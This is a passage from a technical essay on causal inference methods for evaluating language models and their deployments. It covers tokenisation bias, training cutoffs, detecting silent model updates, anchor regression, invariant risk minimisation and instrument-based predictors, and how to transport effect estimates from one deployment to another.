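Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, applied this to the vocabulary of a language model. A program called a tokeniser splits text into subwords from a fixed list. If "hello" is on the list, the model handles it as one unit. If it isn't, the model may handle it as "he" and "llo". Lesci and colleagues define tokenisation bias as the effect of a tokeniser's properties on how well the model predicts a string of characters, and they measured the effect of including a subword in the list.

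Comparing all subwords in the vocabulary with all those outside it would be misleading, because the ones inside are mostly more frequent. But byte-pair encoding, a common algorithm, builds the vocabulary one subword at a time by merging the most frequent adjacent pair. Running it past the intended size produces a ranking, and the developer's chosen vocabulary size is an arbitrary cutoff in it. If that size is 32,000, the subwords ranked 31,990 and 32,010 should be similar, but only the first is in the vocabulary.

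The researchers ranked subwords up to a vocabulary of 320,000, cut the list at the chosen size and trained models with the resulting vocabulary. For each subword near the cutoff, they averaged the log-probability that the model gave its characters across many contexts. They fitted a straight line to these averages by rank, allowing for a jump at the cutoff, over a window of 5,000 subwords. In the smallest model, with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, the average was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside. The jump of 2.88 nats means a string was more than 17 times as probable if it had its own subword.

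| Parameters | Algorithm and vocabulary size | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million | Byte-pair encoding, 8,000 | Smaller than with 32,000 |
| 57 million | Byte-pair encoding, 32,000 | 2.88 nats |
| 57 million | Byte-pair encoding, 128,000 | Similar to 32,000 |
| 57 million | WordPiece (a rival algorithm), 32,000 | 2.51 nats |
| 340 million | Byte-pair encoding, 32,000 | Close to the 850-million model |
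| 850 million | Byte-pair encoding, 32,000 | About 1 nat (2.7 times as probable) |

A perfect model would show no effect, since the characters are equally likely in real text however a tokeniser splits them. An untrained model shows an effect of ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats, because it gives every subword a probability of about 1 in 32,000 and a string split in two gets that probability squared. In the 57-million-parameter model, the effect dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew, even as the model's predictions improved. It didn't shrink during training in the largest models either. These models are all tiny by commercial standards, and the two largest had similar effects, so it is hard to guess how large the effect is in a frontier model.

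#### Checks on the jump

The design fails if something else changes at the cutoff, or if somebody can choose which side a unit falls on. For example, a developer who added favourite words to the vocabulary by hand would invalidate the design, because those words might differ from their neighbours in the ranking. An evaluator can test for this by checking whether word length or frequency jumps at the cutoff. There should be no jump at a false cutoff, such as rank 31,000.

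A steep curve can also look like a jump if the analyst fits a straight line over a wide window. When Lesci and colleagues varied the window, their estimates were unstable below 500 subwords but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. More flexible curves gave similar results. The researchers also dropped subwords contained in longer listed subwords, because adding the longer one to the list changes how often the model sees the shorter one.

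The estimate applies to subwords near the cutoff, which are among the rarest in the vocabulary. Lesci and colleagues suggest that it might hold further from the cutoff, since average log-probability barely changes with rank within the window. This is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how the model would have treated the most common words without their own subwords. The effect is smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the subwords at the cutoff are more frequent, which suggests that it depends on frequency.

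The method avoids training a second model for each subword, but outsiders can rarely use it on existing models because developers seldom publish the ranking beyond the cutoff. The researchers therefore trained their own models.

A company deciding between whole vocabularies needs to estimate the effect of a much larger change. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained models with 54 different tokenisers. Even direct experiments like this can change more than one thing. One tokeniser that made predictions of Tamil worse also encoded Tamil in fewer tokens, so the model trained on fewer Tamil tokens despite seeing more Tamil text. The researchers therefore ran extra training with matched token counts to test whether the vocabulary itself caused the worse predictions.

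#### Dates as cutoffs

The last date of data collection seems a natural cutoff for studying memorisation, because only documents from before it could be in the training data. *SoK* (2024), a review of attempts to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, tried this with scientific preprints from just before and after a cutoff in February 2023. The two groups were hard to tell apart (AUC 0.534, where 0.5 is guessing), which suggests they were similar enough to compare. The method requires a known cutoff date and plenty of documents close to it. Preprints suit it well because more than 10,000 new ones appear each month.

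Wider comparisons lack this advantage. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods before and after its stated knowledge boundary. The success rate was 1.6 points higher before the boundary, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +8.5. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence against memorisation, because the periods also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in topic difficulty. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for those differences. The stated boundary also doesn't establish exactly which documents were in the training data.

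*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a study of stock forecasts, withdraws its earlier claim to use a regression discontinuity design. It compares models with different training cutoffs, split at a median that the researchers recalculate for every stock and date, so there is no fixed threshold at which to look for a jump. A model's cutoff date is also correlated with its architecture, training data and tokeniser, any of which could affect its forecasts.

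### Before and after a model update

Evaluators often compare behaviour before and after a new version and attribute the difference to the new model, though other things may have changed at the same time. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a company can alter a safety classifier or a routing policy without touching the model's weights, and that the same model may behave differently in a chatbot than through its programming interface (API). Such changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints hourly for more than four months and, at five of the providers, detected between 0.9 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year.

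The users may change too. In the routing example, suppose an update to the large model raises its completion rate by 4 points on both easy and hard requests, and in the same week the share of hard requests drops from 50% to 20%.

| Completed within instructions (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model (updated) | 72.5% | 81.7% | +9.2 points |
| Small model (unchanged) | 86.0% | 88.9% | +2.9 points |

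The before-and-after comparison gives 9.2 points, more than twice the true effect. Subtracting the small model's change gives 6.3, which is closer but still too high. The easier mix of requests helps the large model more, so the two models' trends aren't parallel. Comparing hard requests with hard requests and easy with easy gives the correct 4 points.

If both versions are still available, the evaluator can avoid the problem by sending them the same prompts on the same day. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) made a similar comparison of three dated versions of GPT-3.5, with the same prompts for each. It pooled the answers from two versions and repeatedly drew new samples from the pool to see how large a difference chance could produce. As with the two OLMo versions, this comparison measures the effect of the whole update rather than any one part of it.

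#### Changes nobody announced

When the old version of a system is no longer available, a comparison group can help estimate the effect of a change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Grok 4 to score a piece of pseudo-science. On the web interface, the average score rose from 33.2 to 71.0 within two weeks in autumn 2025, while the average through the API stayed at 24.8. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore 37.8 points. Because the API scores held steady, the cause was probably something specific to the website, such as its system prompt, rather than a change to the shared model. The size of the shift is less certain, because the earlier web scores ranged from 10 to 92.

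*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) had no comparison group. It measured the coupling between an AI agent and the GPT-4o model that evaluated it. The coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same version name and protocol. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be sampling noise, but a fault in the test software could also have produced eight exact zeros. Running another model through the same software in both months would have helped rule that out. As *You've Changed* (2025) says of its own detection method, finding that a model has changed does not determine why an application behaves differently.

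Frequent measurement makes these comparisons more informative. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days. Scores for past government actions, on a scale from −5 to +5, differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than within a day. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the daily reshuffling of the questions. An evaluator who asked the questions once before an update and once after, in a different order, might have mistaken this extra difference for an effect of the update.

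The daily record also showed three changes in the services. The clearest was in Claude Sonnet 5, which on six days reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual. Its answers shifted on exactly those days, returning to normal on 22 September and shifting again on the 23rd. News or a gradual trend would be unlikely to switch on and off like that, so the evidence for a change in the service is much stronger than it would be for a single step. Mistral's chatbot changed once, in the middle of the month, and stayed changed. The evidence for a service change there is that the shift coincided with a change in the interface, and that the other chatbots showed no similar lasting shift on the same questions.

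Even a well-identified effect of one update is a poor predictor of the next update's effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study, compared five pairs of model versions as essay graders. Grading severity shifted in all five pairs. Scoring agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. An average can also hide losses on particular tasks, which *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls negative flips. A company that relies on a model for one kind of request therefore needs to test that kind separately after every update.

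## Training predictors that hold when conditions shift

A developer may want a predictor that stays accurate after conditions change, for example the part of a router that guesses whether the small model will complete a request. The sources of variation that identify causal effects can also help to train such a predictor. The approach is to treat a shift as an intervention, state the set of shifts that might happen, and choose the predictor whose largest error over that set is smallest. In symbols, the developer solves

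min over f of the max over i in I of E_i[(Y − f(X))²],

where I is the set of possible interventions and E_i is the average under intervention i. If I contains only the training conditions, the solution is ordinary regression. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what else belongs in I.

### When the causal function is the safest choice

In the earlier linear system, X = A + U and Y = X + U + e, where A is an outside influence on X and U is the hidden confounder. Predicting Y with the causal slope of 1 gives a mean squared error of 2.0 however X changes, while the error from using the ordinary regression slope of 1.5 can grow.

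Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out how far this advantage extends. They write Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ is noise that may depend on hidden confounders. Interventions can change X, or an outside variable that influences X, but they leave the equation for Y alone. The mean squared error of any other predictor h under intervention i is then

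E_i[(f(X) − h(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E_i[ξ(f(X) − h(X))].

The middle term is the error of the causal function, which is the same under every intervention. The first term can't be negative, so h can have a lower error than f only if the last term is negative, which requires X to carry information about ξ. An intervention that makes X independent of the confounders, such as replacing a router with a coin flip, removes that information and sets the last term to zero. If the set I contains one such intervention, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the causal function. For linear predictors, Christiansen and colleagues prove the same result when the shifts can spread X without limit in every direction.

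If the shifts are milder, a predictor optimized for the set of shifts the developer expects can have a lower worst-case error than the causal function. Its worst-case error is no higher than the causal function's as long as the real shifts stay within that set, but it can be higher if they go outside it.

### When no method can succeed

The causal function is useful only if the training data identify it, and only over the values of X that they cover. For example, a predictor of completion might be trained on requests of up to 2,000 words and then deployed on longer ones. Many continuous curves that agree on the short requests differ on the long ones. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the true function could be any continuous function, any predictor's excess error outside the training range could be arbitrarily large, even when the data identify the causal function perfectly inside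 that range.

Assumptions about the shape of the function reduce the problem. Suppose, for example, that the chance of completion changes by at most 1 percentage point per 100 words, and that the new requests are at most 500 words longer than any in the training data. The true curve could then rise or fall by up to 5 points from its value at 2,000 words, so two permitted curves that agree on the training data could differ by up to 10 points. In general, the excess mean squared error is at most (2δK)², where K is the steepest slope allowed and δ is the farthest distance outside the training range. This bound holds when every shift removes the confounding; other cases add further terms. NILE, an estimator built by Christiansen and colleagues, relies on the stronger assumption that the function continues in a straight line beyond the data.

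New values of the outside variable A cause a similar difficulty. If A takes values that never occurred in training, and nobody knows how X responds to them, any predictor except the causal one could have an arbitrarily large error, even if Y depends linearly on X. A may also be a category, such as the customer a request comes from. A new customer can send requests unlike any in the training data, and more records from the old customers won't show how accurate the predictor will be on those requests.

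Christiansen and colleagues also show that the set of interventions needs limits. If a shift turns X into a multiple of the hidden confounder, for example, the new relationship between X and Y depends on the confounder's scale, which we can't learn from the training data.

### Anchor regression

Developers rarely face unlimited shifts, and the causal slope gives up accuracy to guard against them. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise. They call the outside variable A an anchor. It could record the time period, location or experimental batch each observation came from, and the predictor doesn't need it at the time of use. For each candidate slope b, their method splits the prediction error into the part that a straight-line function of A can predict, written P_A, and the rest. It then minimises

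E[((1 − P_A)(Y − bX))²] + γ·E[(P_A(Y − bX))²].

The analyst chooses the penalty γ. With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary regression. As γ grows, errors that vary with A count for more, and the solution approaches that of two-stage least squares. With γ = 0, those errors don't count, which amounts to controlling for A.

In the linear system, the error is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)U + e. The part that A predicts has variance (1 − b)² and the rest has variance (2 − b)² + 1. Minimising (2 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)² gives

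b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ),

which is 2 for γ = 0, 1.5 for γ = 1 and 1.25 for γ = 3, and approaches 1 as γ increases. The calculation needs no special software. The analyst multiplies the part of X and Y that A predicts by √γ and runs an ordinary regression on the result. For γ = 3, the new variables are √3·A + U and √3·A + 2U + e, and the slope is (3 + 2)/(3 + 1) = 1.25.

The table shows the mean squared error of each slope when the variance of A changes from its training value of 1.

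| Mean squared error (invented) | A constant | Variance 1 | Variance 3 | Variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 (γ = 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Slope 1.5 (ordinary regression) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.75 |
| Slope 1.25 (γ = 3) | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| Slope 1 (causal) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary regression has a lower error than the causal slope until the variance of A triples. Anchor regression with γ = 3 beats both when the variance is between about 1.7 and 7. At a variance of 10, the causal slope beats both of the others, but anchor regression with γ = 10 would do slightly better, with a slope of 1.09 and an error of 1.91.

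Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear systems, the penalised error equals the worst-case error over shifts in the directions in which A moved the system during training, with γ limiting the size of the shifts. In the example, γ = 3 covers any shift in which the influence that replaces A has a mean square of up to 3. The penalised error is 1.75, which matches the table's entry for a variance of 3. The developer can therefore choose γ by asking how much larger the future variation might be than the variation in training. The answer may be unknown, but the question is more concrete than asking how "robust" a predictor should be.

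#### Older estimators with the same form

Econometricians had used estimators with this algebraic form, called K-class estimators, since the 1950s, mainly to improve on two-stage least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing the connection. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) proves that K-class estimators in general protect against bounded shifts in the outside variables. The thesis also proposes PULSE, a method for setting the penalty from the data. PULSE stays as close to ordinary regression as it can while the errors still pass a test of being uncorrelated with the instruments. The method suits an analyst who wants the causal slope and has weak instruments. It doesn't account for the size of the next shift, so a developer who cares about prediction might reasonably choose a different penalty.

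#### Shifts in the confounder

The figures in the table assume that only A changes. If the variance of U rises to 10 instead, the causal slope has an error of 11, while ordinary regression has an error of 3.75. The causal slope does badly because it ignores the information X gives about U, and U now accounts for most of the variation in Y. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar result in a simulation where the shift affects a hidden confounder. The direct causal effect predicted worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift, and anchor regression did best for medium and large shifts.

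Anchor regression can help there because it doesn't require A to be a valid instrument. Suppose A influences the confounder instead of acting on X directly, so that U = A + w, X = U + v and Y = X + U + e, where w, v and e are independent noise. As γ grows, the slope moves towards 2, away from the causal value of 1. That is the right direction for prediction, because a slope of 2 removes U from the error, but reading that slope as the causal effect would overstate the effect by a factor of two. The choice of anchor determines which shifts the predictor can withstand. A predictor that uses the week as its anchor has some protection against changes like those between past weeks, but not necessarily against a move to another country.

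### Invariant prediction across environments

Many datasets come from several sources, or environments, and have no obvious instrument. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction for such data. The analyst tests whether each subset of the recorded variables has the same relation to the outcome in every environment. The analyst then keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

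The two towns in the ice cream example can serve as environments. In any given weather, the same share of people want ice cream in both towns, so the subset containing only weather passes. The subset containing both weather and shorts also passes, because adding shorts changes nothing. The subset containing only shorts fails, because the share of people in shorts who want ice cream differs between the towns. The empty subset also fails if one town has more sunny days. Weather is the only variable in both passing subsets, so the method identifies it as a cause.

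The method guarantees, at a confidence level the analyst picks, that every variable it reports is a direct cause of the outcome. In its basic form, the method requires that the equation for the outcome is the same in every environment and that no hidden variable confounds the relation. If nobody recorded the weather, every subset in the example would fail and the method would report nothing. It can also report nothing when the environments are too similar, because many subsets then pass and no variable appears in all of them. An empty result is safer than a wrong one, but it gives the developer no predictor to deploy.

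#### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes little sense for an image or a text, where no single pixel or word is a cause. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such inputs in 2019. A network learns a representation of the input, and the aim is for a single final layer on top of it to be the best possible one in every environment at once. Solving that exactly is hard, so in practice they minimise

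Σ_e [R_e(φ) + λ·(the squared gradient of R_e(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, φ is the network's output and λ is the weight on the penalty. The gradient is zero if rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in that environment.

The best-known test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) was to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that classified every digit correctly by shape would score 75%. Each digit was also red or green, and its colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored about 17% in the test, while one trained with IRM scored about 67%.

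IRM doesn't solve the hidden-confounder problem in the linear system. Suppose the variance of A is 1 in one environment and 10 in another. The best-fitting slopes are then 1.5 and 1.09, so IRM would penalise the causal slope of 1 in both environments. The only slope with no penalty in either is zero, which ignores X. An instrument does work here because it requires the errors to be unrelated to the environment but allows them to be related to X.

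#### Theoretical and benchmark criticism

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed that IRM can fail in a linear model of classification unless there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses spurious features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower training loss than the intended predictor. For nonlinear networks, they constructed a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's objective in training but behaves like an ordinarily trained one when the test data differ enough from the training data. Pritish Kamath and colleagues later found small variants of the coloured-digit problem in which the practical form of IRM generalises worse than ordinary training.

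Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared many methods on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), tuning all of them with the same care. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. On coloured digits, IRM clearly beat ordinary training when they chose its settings with data from the test environment, but not when they used only data from the training environments, which is all a developer has when preparing for an unknown deployment.

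One reply is that most of those datasets pose a different problem. Photographs and sketches of dogs look different, but a network can recognise the dog in both, so there may be no unstable correlation for IRM to remove. In *OoD-Bench*, Nanyang Ye and colleagues (2022) measured which datasets have new kinds of input and which have changing correlations, and found that methods that helped with one often had limitations on the other. In a theoretical reply, Kartik Ahuja and colleagues (2021) proved that in some classification problems where invariance alone is not enough, the guarantee can be restored by also limiting how much information the representation keeps.

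These replies support the principle of invariance when a correlation changes between the training environments. They don't supply the missing environments or a way to choose the settings. Ordinary training is therefore hard to beat, and a developer should adopt IRM only if it does better on whole environments held out from training.

### Nonlinear methods that use instruments

Anchor regression can only respond to an outside variable A that moves the average of X or Y. *Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) uses any change in their distribution. In one of its examples, X = A·U + v and Y = X + U + e, where v and e are independent noise. A changes the spread of X but not its average, so two-stage least squares cannot estimate the slope. If A is independent of U and e, however, the causal slope is the only one in this example whose errors are independent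 of A.

HSIC-X trains a predictor by gradient descent to make its errors as independent of A as possible. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that is zero only when two variables are independent. Training can get stuck on a poor solution, so the method tests whether the finished predictor's errors are independent of A and, if the predictor fails, restarts training from new random values. A second version, HSIC-X-pen, adds the ordinary prediction loss and gives it as much weight as possible while the predictor still passes the test.

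If a predictor's errors have the same distribution at every value of A, changing how often each value occurs can't change its average loss. This guarantee covers only values of A that occurred in training. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the best predictor with this property is also worst-case optimal if one of the possible shifts removes the confounding from the variables that A influences.

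Several predictors may satisfy the condition, and the causal function may not be the best of them. For example, the linear system could include a second recorded variable, X₂ = U + v, where v has variance 1. X₂ has no effect on Y, but it provides information about U, and its relationship to U doesn't change with A. The predictor X + 0.5X₂ has an error of 1.5 at any variance of A, compared with 2.0 for the causal slope alone. Ordinary regression on both variables has a lower error in training, 1.33, but its error rises to 2.33 when the variance of A reaches 10.

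In a simulation with such a clue, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained on 3,000 observations in which A was mostly low and tested on data in which it was increasingly high. The shift affected HSIC-X-pen and the true causal function much less than ordinary and anchor regression. HSIC-X-pen also predicted better than the causal function when the shift was small. The simulated data satisfy the method's assumptions, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how often real data behave the same way.

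The application of HSIC-X to real data estimates an effect but does not test whether predictions hold when conditions shift. It used 3,010 records from an American survey, with growing up near a college as the instrument for years of schooling. HSIC-X estimated that one more year of schooling raises the logarithm of wages by 0.160 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.208), while two-stage least squares estimated 0.142 (0.050 to 0.273). HSIC-X is more precise because it assumes that the instrument is independent of the hidden influences on wages, not just uncorrelated with them. This assumption could fail if people who grew up near colleges had the same average ability as others but a wider spread of ability.

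#### Boosted control functions

When X contains many variables and there are few instruments, the causal function often cannot be identified. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) shows that a developer may still be able to find a worst-case optimal predictor. The paper assumes that A shifts the average of X linearly, but it allows Y to depend on X through any curve.

The boosted control function builds on the control function, an older technique from econometrics. In the older technique, the analyst predicts X from A and keeps the remainder, which contains whatever the confounder contributed to X. Including the remainder in a regression for Y separates the effect of X from the confounding. The analyst can't compute the full remainder when the predictor is used, because A is then unknown. But A does not affect some combinations of the X variables, and the boosted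 control function uses whatever information these contain about the confounder. In the example above, X₂ is such a variable, and the method would give X + 0.5X₂.

Gnecco and colleagues tested it on house prices in California. Latitude and longitude help to predict prices in places that the training data cover, but a model that uses them as inputs has to extrapolate in new areas, so they used location as the outside variable instead. The resulting predictor was more accurate than standard methods under shifts absent from the training data, and about as accurate otherwise. This test is closer to a developer's problem than a simulation would be. The guarantee still requires new data to stay within the training range or the function to extrapolate in a known way, and a new area can easily violate both conditions.

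#### The distributional instrumental variable method

An average prediction can hide rare bad outcomes. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) presents a method for estimating the whole distribution Y would have if someone set X to a given value. Neural networks generate X from the instrument and random noise, then Y from X and more noise. The two steps share some of the noise, which represents the hidden confounder. The analyst trains the networks to reproduce the joint distribution of X and Y at each value of the instrument, then fixes X and draws new noise to generate values of Y.

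Their most relevant experiment used measurements from single cells to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data contained 11,485 undisturbed cells and nine smaller groups of cells. In each smaller group, scientists had used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to disturb one of the nine predictor genes. The instrument was the group a cell belonged to. More than 400 other groups had disturbances to genes outside the ten, and Holovchak and colleagues tested on the 50 whose data differed most from the training data. The table gives the mean squared error across those 50 groups, averaged over ten runs.

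| Method | Median environment | 95th percentile | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional instrumental variables | 0.245 | 0.683 | 0.697 |
| DeepGMM | 0.247 | 0.496 | 0.530 |
| HSIC-X | 0.270 | 0.736 | 0.754 |
| Engression | 0.630 | 1.080 | 1.101 |
| Linear control function | 7.412 | 9.924 | 12.848 |

DeepGMM is an earlier neural-network method for instruments, and engression fits the distribution of Y given X without using an instrument. The three best methods all use the instrument, and their median errors are less than half that of engression. This is evidence that information about environments can help under strong shifts. But using an instrument does not ensure accurate predictions, since the control function also used it and did far worse, perhaps because the disturbances did not move the nine genes in enough different ways. The comparison also lacks a plain regression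 trained to minimise squared error, the baseline that has been hard to beat on images.

The new method has a tiny lead at the median, but DeepGMM had clearly lower errors in the hardest environments, so it did better by the worst-case standard that motivates this approach. Holovchak and colleagues also retrained each method nine times, leaving out one disturbed group each time, and measured how much the predictions changed. The new method was the most stable, with a score of 0.496 against 5.309 for DeepGMM (lower is better). Since the most stable method did not have the lowest error under the strongest shifts, developers have reason to measure both stability and error.

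The researchers also chose the target gene partly because it seemed to respond to the other genes without influencing them. The disturbances therefore plausibly left the target gene's equation unchanged, as all these methods require.

### Whether this works for large language models

None of the experiments above trained or tested a large language model, so they don't show that any of these methods works on one. The closest attempt may be *Invariant Language Modeling* (2022), in which Maxime Peyrard and colleagues adapted IRM to text. They gave each source of text its own output layer on top of a shared network. They reported that this did better than ordinary training in tests with artificial noise, a planted spurious correlation and text from new sources. Their models were the size of RoBERTa, far smaller than current systems.

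Several of the conditions look hard to meet at a larger scale. A language model may use thousands of spurious features, while its developer may have labels for only a few dozen sources of text, which Rosenfeld and colleagues' result suggests is too few. The labels also have to mark differences that resemble future shifts. New topics and new kinds of request extend the range of the inputs, and Christiansen and colleagues prove that success in that case depends on assumptions about extrapolation, which are hard even to state for text.

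A more realistic use is a small predictor that takes a language model's output as its input. The routing company could use an existing model to convert each request into a list of numbers, then use anchor regression, with the week as the anchor, to predict whether the small model will complete the request. It could check the result by training on the earlier weeks, testing on the later ones and comparing the errors with those of ordinary regression. The penalty might help if the mix of requests changes from week to week. But if the company updates the small model, the relation between requests and completion changes, and none of the guarantees in this section applies.

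## Carrying an estimate to a new deployment

Using the large model instead of the small one adds 12.5 points to the completion rate in the routing example, but that average belongs to a deployment where half of the requests are hard. Suppose the company offers the same two models to a new customer, and 80% of this customer's requests are hard. The large model adds 20 points on hard requests and 5 on easy ones. If the completion rates within each group stay the same, its average effect for the new customer is

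0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points.

In general, let τ(x) be the average effect among requests with features x, and P*(x) the share of such requests in the new deployment. The transport formula is

effect in the new deployment = Σ τ(x)·P*(x),

where the sum covers every kind of request. The evaluator needs outcomes only from the old deployment. A sample of the new customer's requests is enough to work out the shares.

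With the router's logs, the evaluator can get the same answer by multiplying each request's inverse-propensity weight by the ratio of its group's new share to its old share. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for hard requests and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for easy ones. The weighted completion rates are 75% for the large model and 58% for the small one. The standard error of the estimate rises from about 2.9 points to 4.2, because the estimate now depends more on the 100 hard requests that the small model handled.

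The overall average of 12.5 points would not have been enough. Effects of 25 points on hard requests and zero on easy ones give the same average but would imply 20 points for the new customer, while the reverse pattern would imply 5. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, therefore argues that whoever reports a result has to keep the detail that a later claim will need. The 18.5-point estimate from the outages has the same limitation until someone splits it by difficulty.

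### What has to stay the same

Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Julie Mortimer studied this problem in 2005, when they asked how well experiments with past training programmes predict the effect of a new programme elsewhere. Their conditions, put in terms of requests, are these:

- Among requests with the same recorded features, the deployment a request comes from is unrelated to its potential outcomes.
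- Every kind of request in the new deployment also occurred in the old one.
- The two conditions being compared are the same in both places.

New tools can break the last condition. Suppose the new customer gives both models a calculator, and the completion rates on hard requests become 80% for the large model and 75% for the small one. The large model's advantage on hard requests is then 5 points, the same as on easy requests, so its average effect is 5 points rather than the 17 given by the formula. New instructions could even make the effect negative. If the customer demands answers under 100 words and the large model often exceeds that limit on hard requests, its completion rate on those requests might fall to 45% while the small model's stays at 50%. The average effect would then be 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3 points.

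Hotz and colleagues checked part of this by comparing the control groups of four American experiments from the mid-1980s. These groups received no programme services, so differences in their earnings had to come from the people or the places. Adjusting for past earnings and personal characteristics removed many of those differences among people with some previous work experience.

If the new customer already uses the small model, the routing company could run the same check by comparing that model's rates there with the old 90% and 50%. The check would detect the effect of the calculator, because the small model's rate on hard requests would be 75%, but not that of the word limit, which changes only the large model's rate. Sending a few hundred requests to both models under the new conditions would be a better test.

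Whether an effect stays the same also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a stricter standard halves both rates on hard requests, to 35% and 25%, the difference shrinks from 20 points to 10 while the ratio remains 1.4. An evaluator who assumes the difference stays constant will therefore make a different forecast from the same data than one who assumes the ratio does, and needs a reason for the choice.

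### Choosing what to reweight by

Adding features to the formula is not always safer. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim used selection diagrams to work out which features belong in it. The analyst draws a graph of the causes in the old setting, then adds a marker pointing at each variable whose behaviour may differ in the new one. Reweighting by a set of features is valid if, given those features and the assigned condition, the markers carry no further information about the outcome.

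In the routing example, a marker points at difficulty, which affects the outcome. Reweighting by difficulty blocks that path. In the calculator example, a marker points directly at the outcome, so no choice of features blocks it. For more complicated diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm that finds a valid formula whenever one exists.

A third diagram shows how reweighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose the company logs only the length of each request. In the old deployment, 80% of hard requests and 20% of easy ones are long, so the large model adds 17 points on long requests and 8 on short ones. The new customer's requests are no harder, but its software pads them with a standard template, so 80% are long. Reweighting by length gives 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 8 = 15.2 points, while the true effect is still 12.5. Length mattered only because harder requests tended to be longer, and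 the template makes requests longer without making them harder. An evaluator can't detect this error from the two distributions of length and needs to know why they differ.

### Sites that adopt first

The best-known evidence that an estimate can fail to carry over to new settings comes from energy conservation. Opower mailed American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Hunt Allcott (2015) analysed 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households. He used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict the effects at the other 101. The predictions substantially overstated the savings.

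Each of the ten trials was sound, but the early sites were not typical. Utilities in more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, which could save more. Adjusting for recorded household characteristics didn't remove all of the difference.

AI companies choose their pilot customers in much the same way. A customer who volunteers to test a new agent probably has suitable work for it and staff who want it to succeed. Adding a tenth such customer narrows the confidence interval, but the estimate is still of the effect on enthusiastic customers. Choosing pilot customers at random from the whole customer list would address the problem directly, even if some refuse.

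### From test prompts to natural text

Text has too many features for a table of groups. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, developed a method for carrying an effect from one collection of texts to another. They had in mind experiments in which researchers write passages and randomly vary their attributes. These experiments give a valid comparison, but *Text-Transport* points out that the passages are artificial. People who read or write natural text may respond differently.

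The method weights each experimental text by its probability in the target collection divided by its probability in the experiment. Those probabilities are unknown, but a classifier trained to distinguish the two collections can estimate their ratio. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of texts from each and gives a text an 80% chance of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In a study of hate speech on social media, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael found that effects differed significantly between collections, so an analyst who skipped the weighting would have reported the wrong effects.

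The later doubly robust estimator for isolated effects can use the same weights. Lin and colleagues average its outcome model's predictions over texts from the target collection, so they don't need recorded responses to those texts. This would suit an evaluator who has a sample of user prompts but has run experiments only on test prompts.

The weights become useless when the classifier can almost always tell a test prompt from a user's prompt, because nearly every test prompt then gets a weight close to zero and a handful determine the estimate. Traditional evaluations of language models may well have this problem, as some figures from OpenAI below suggest.

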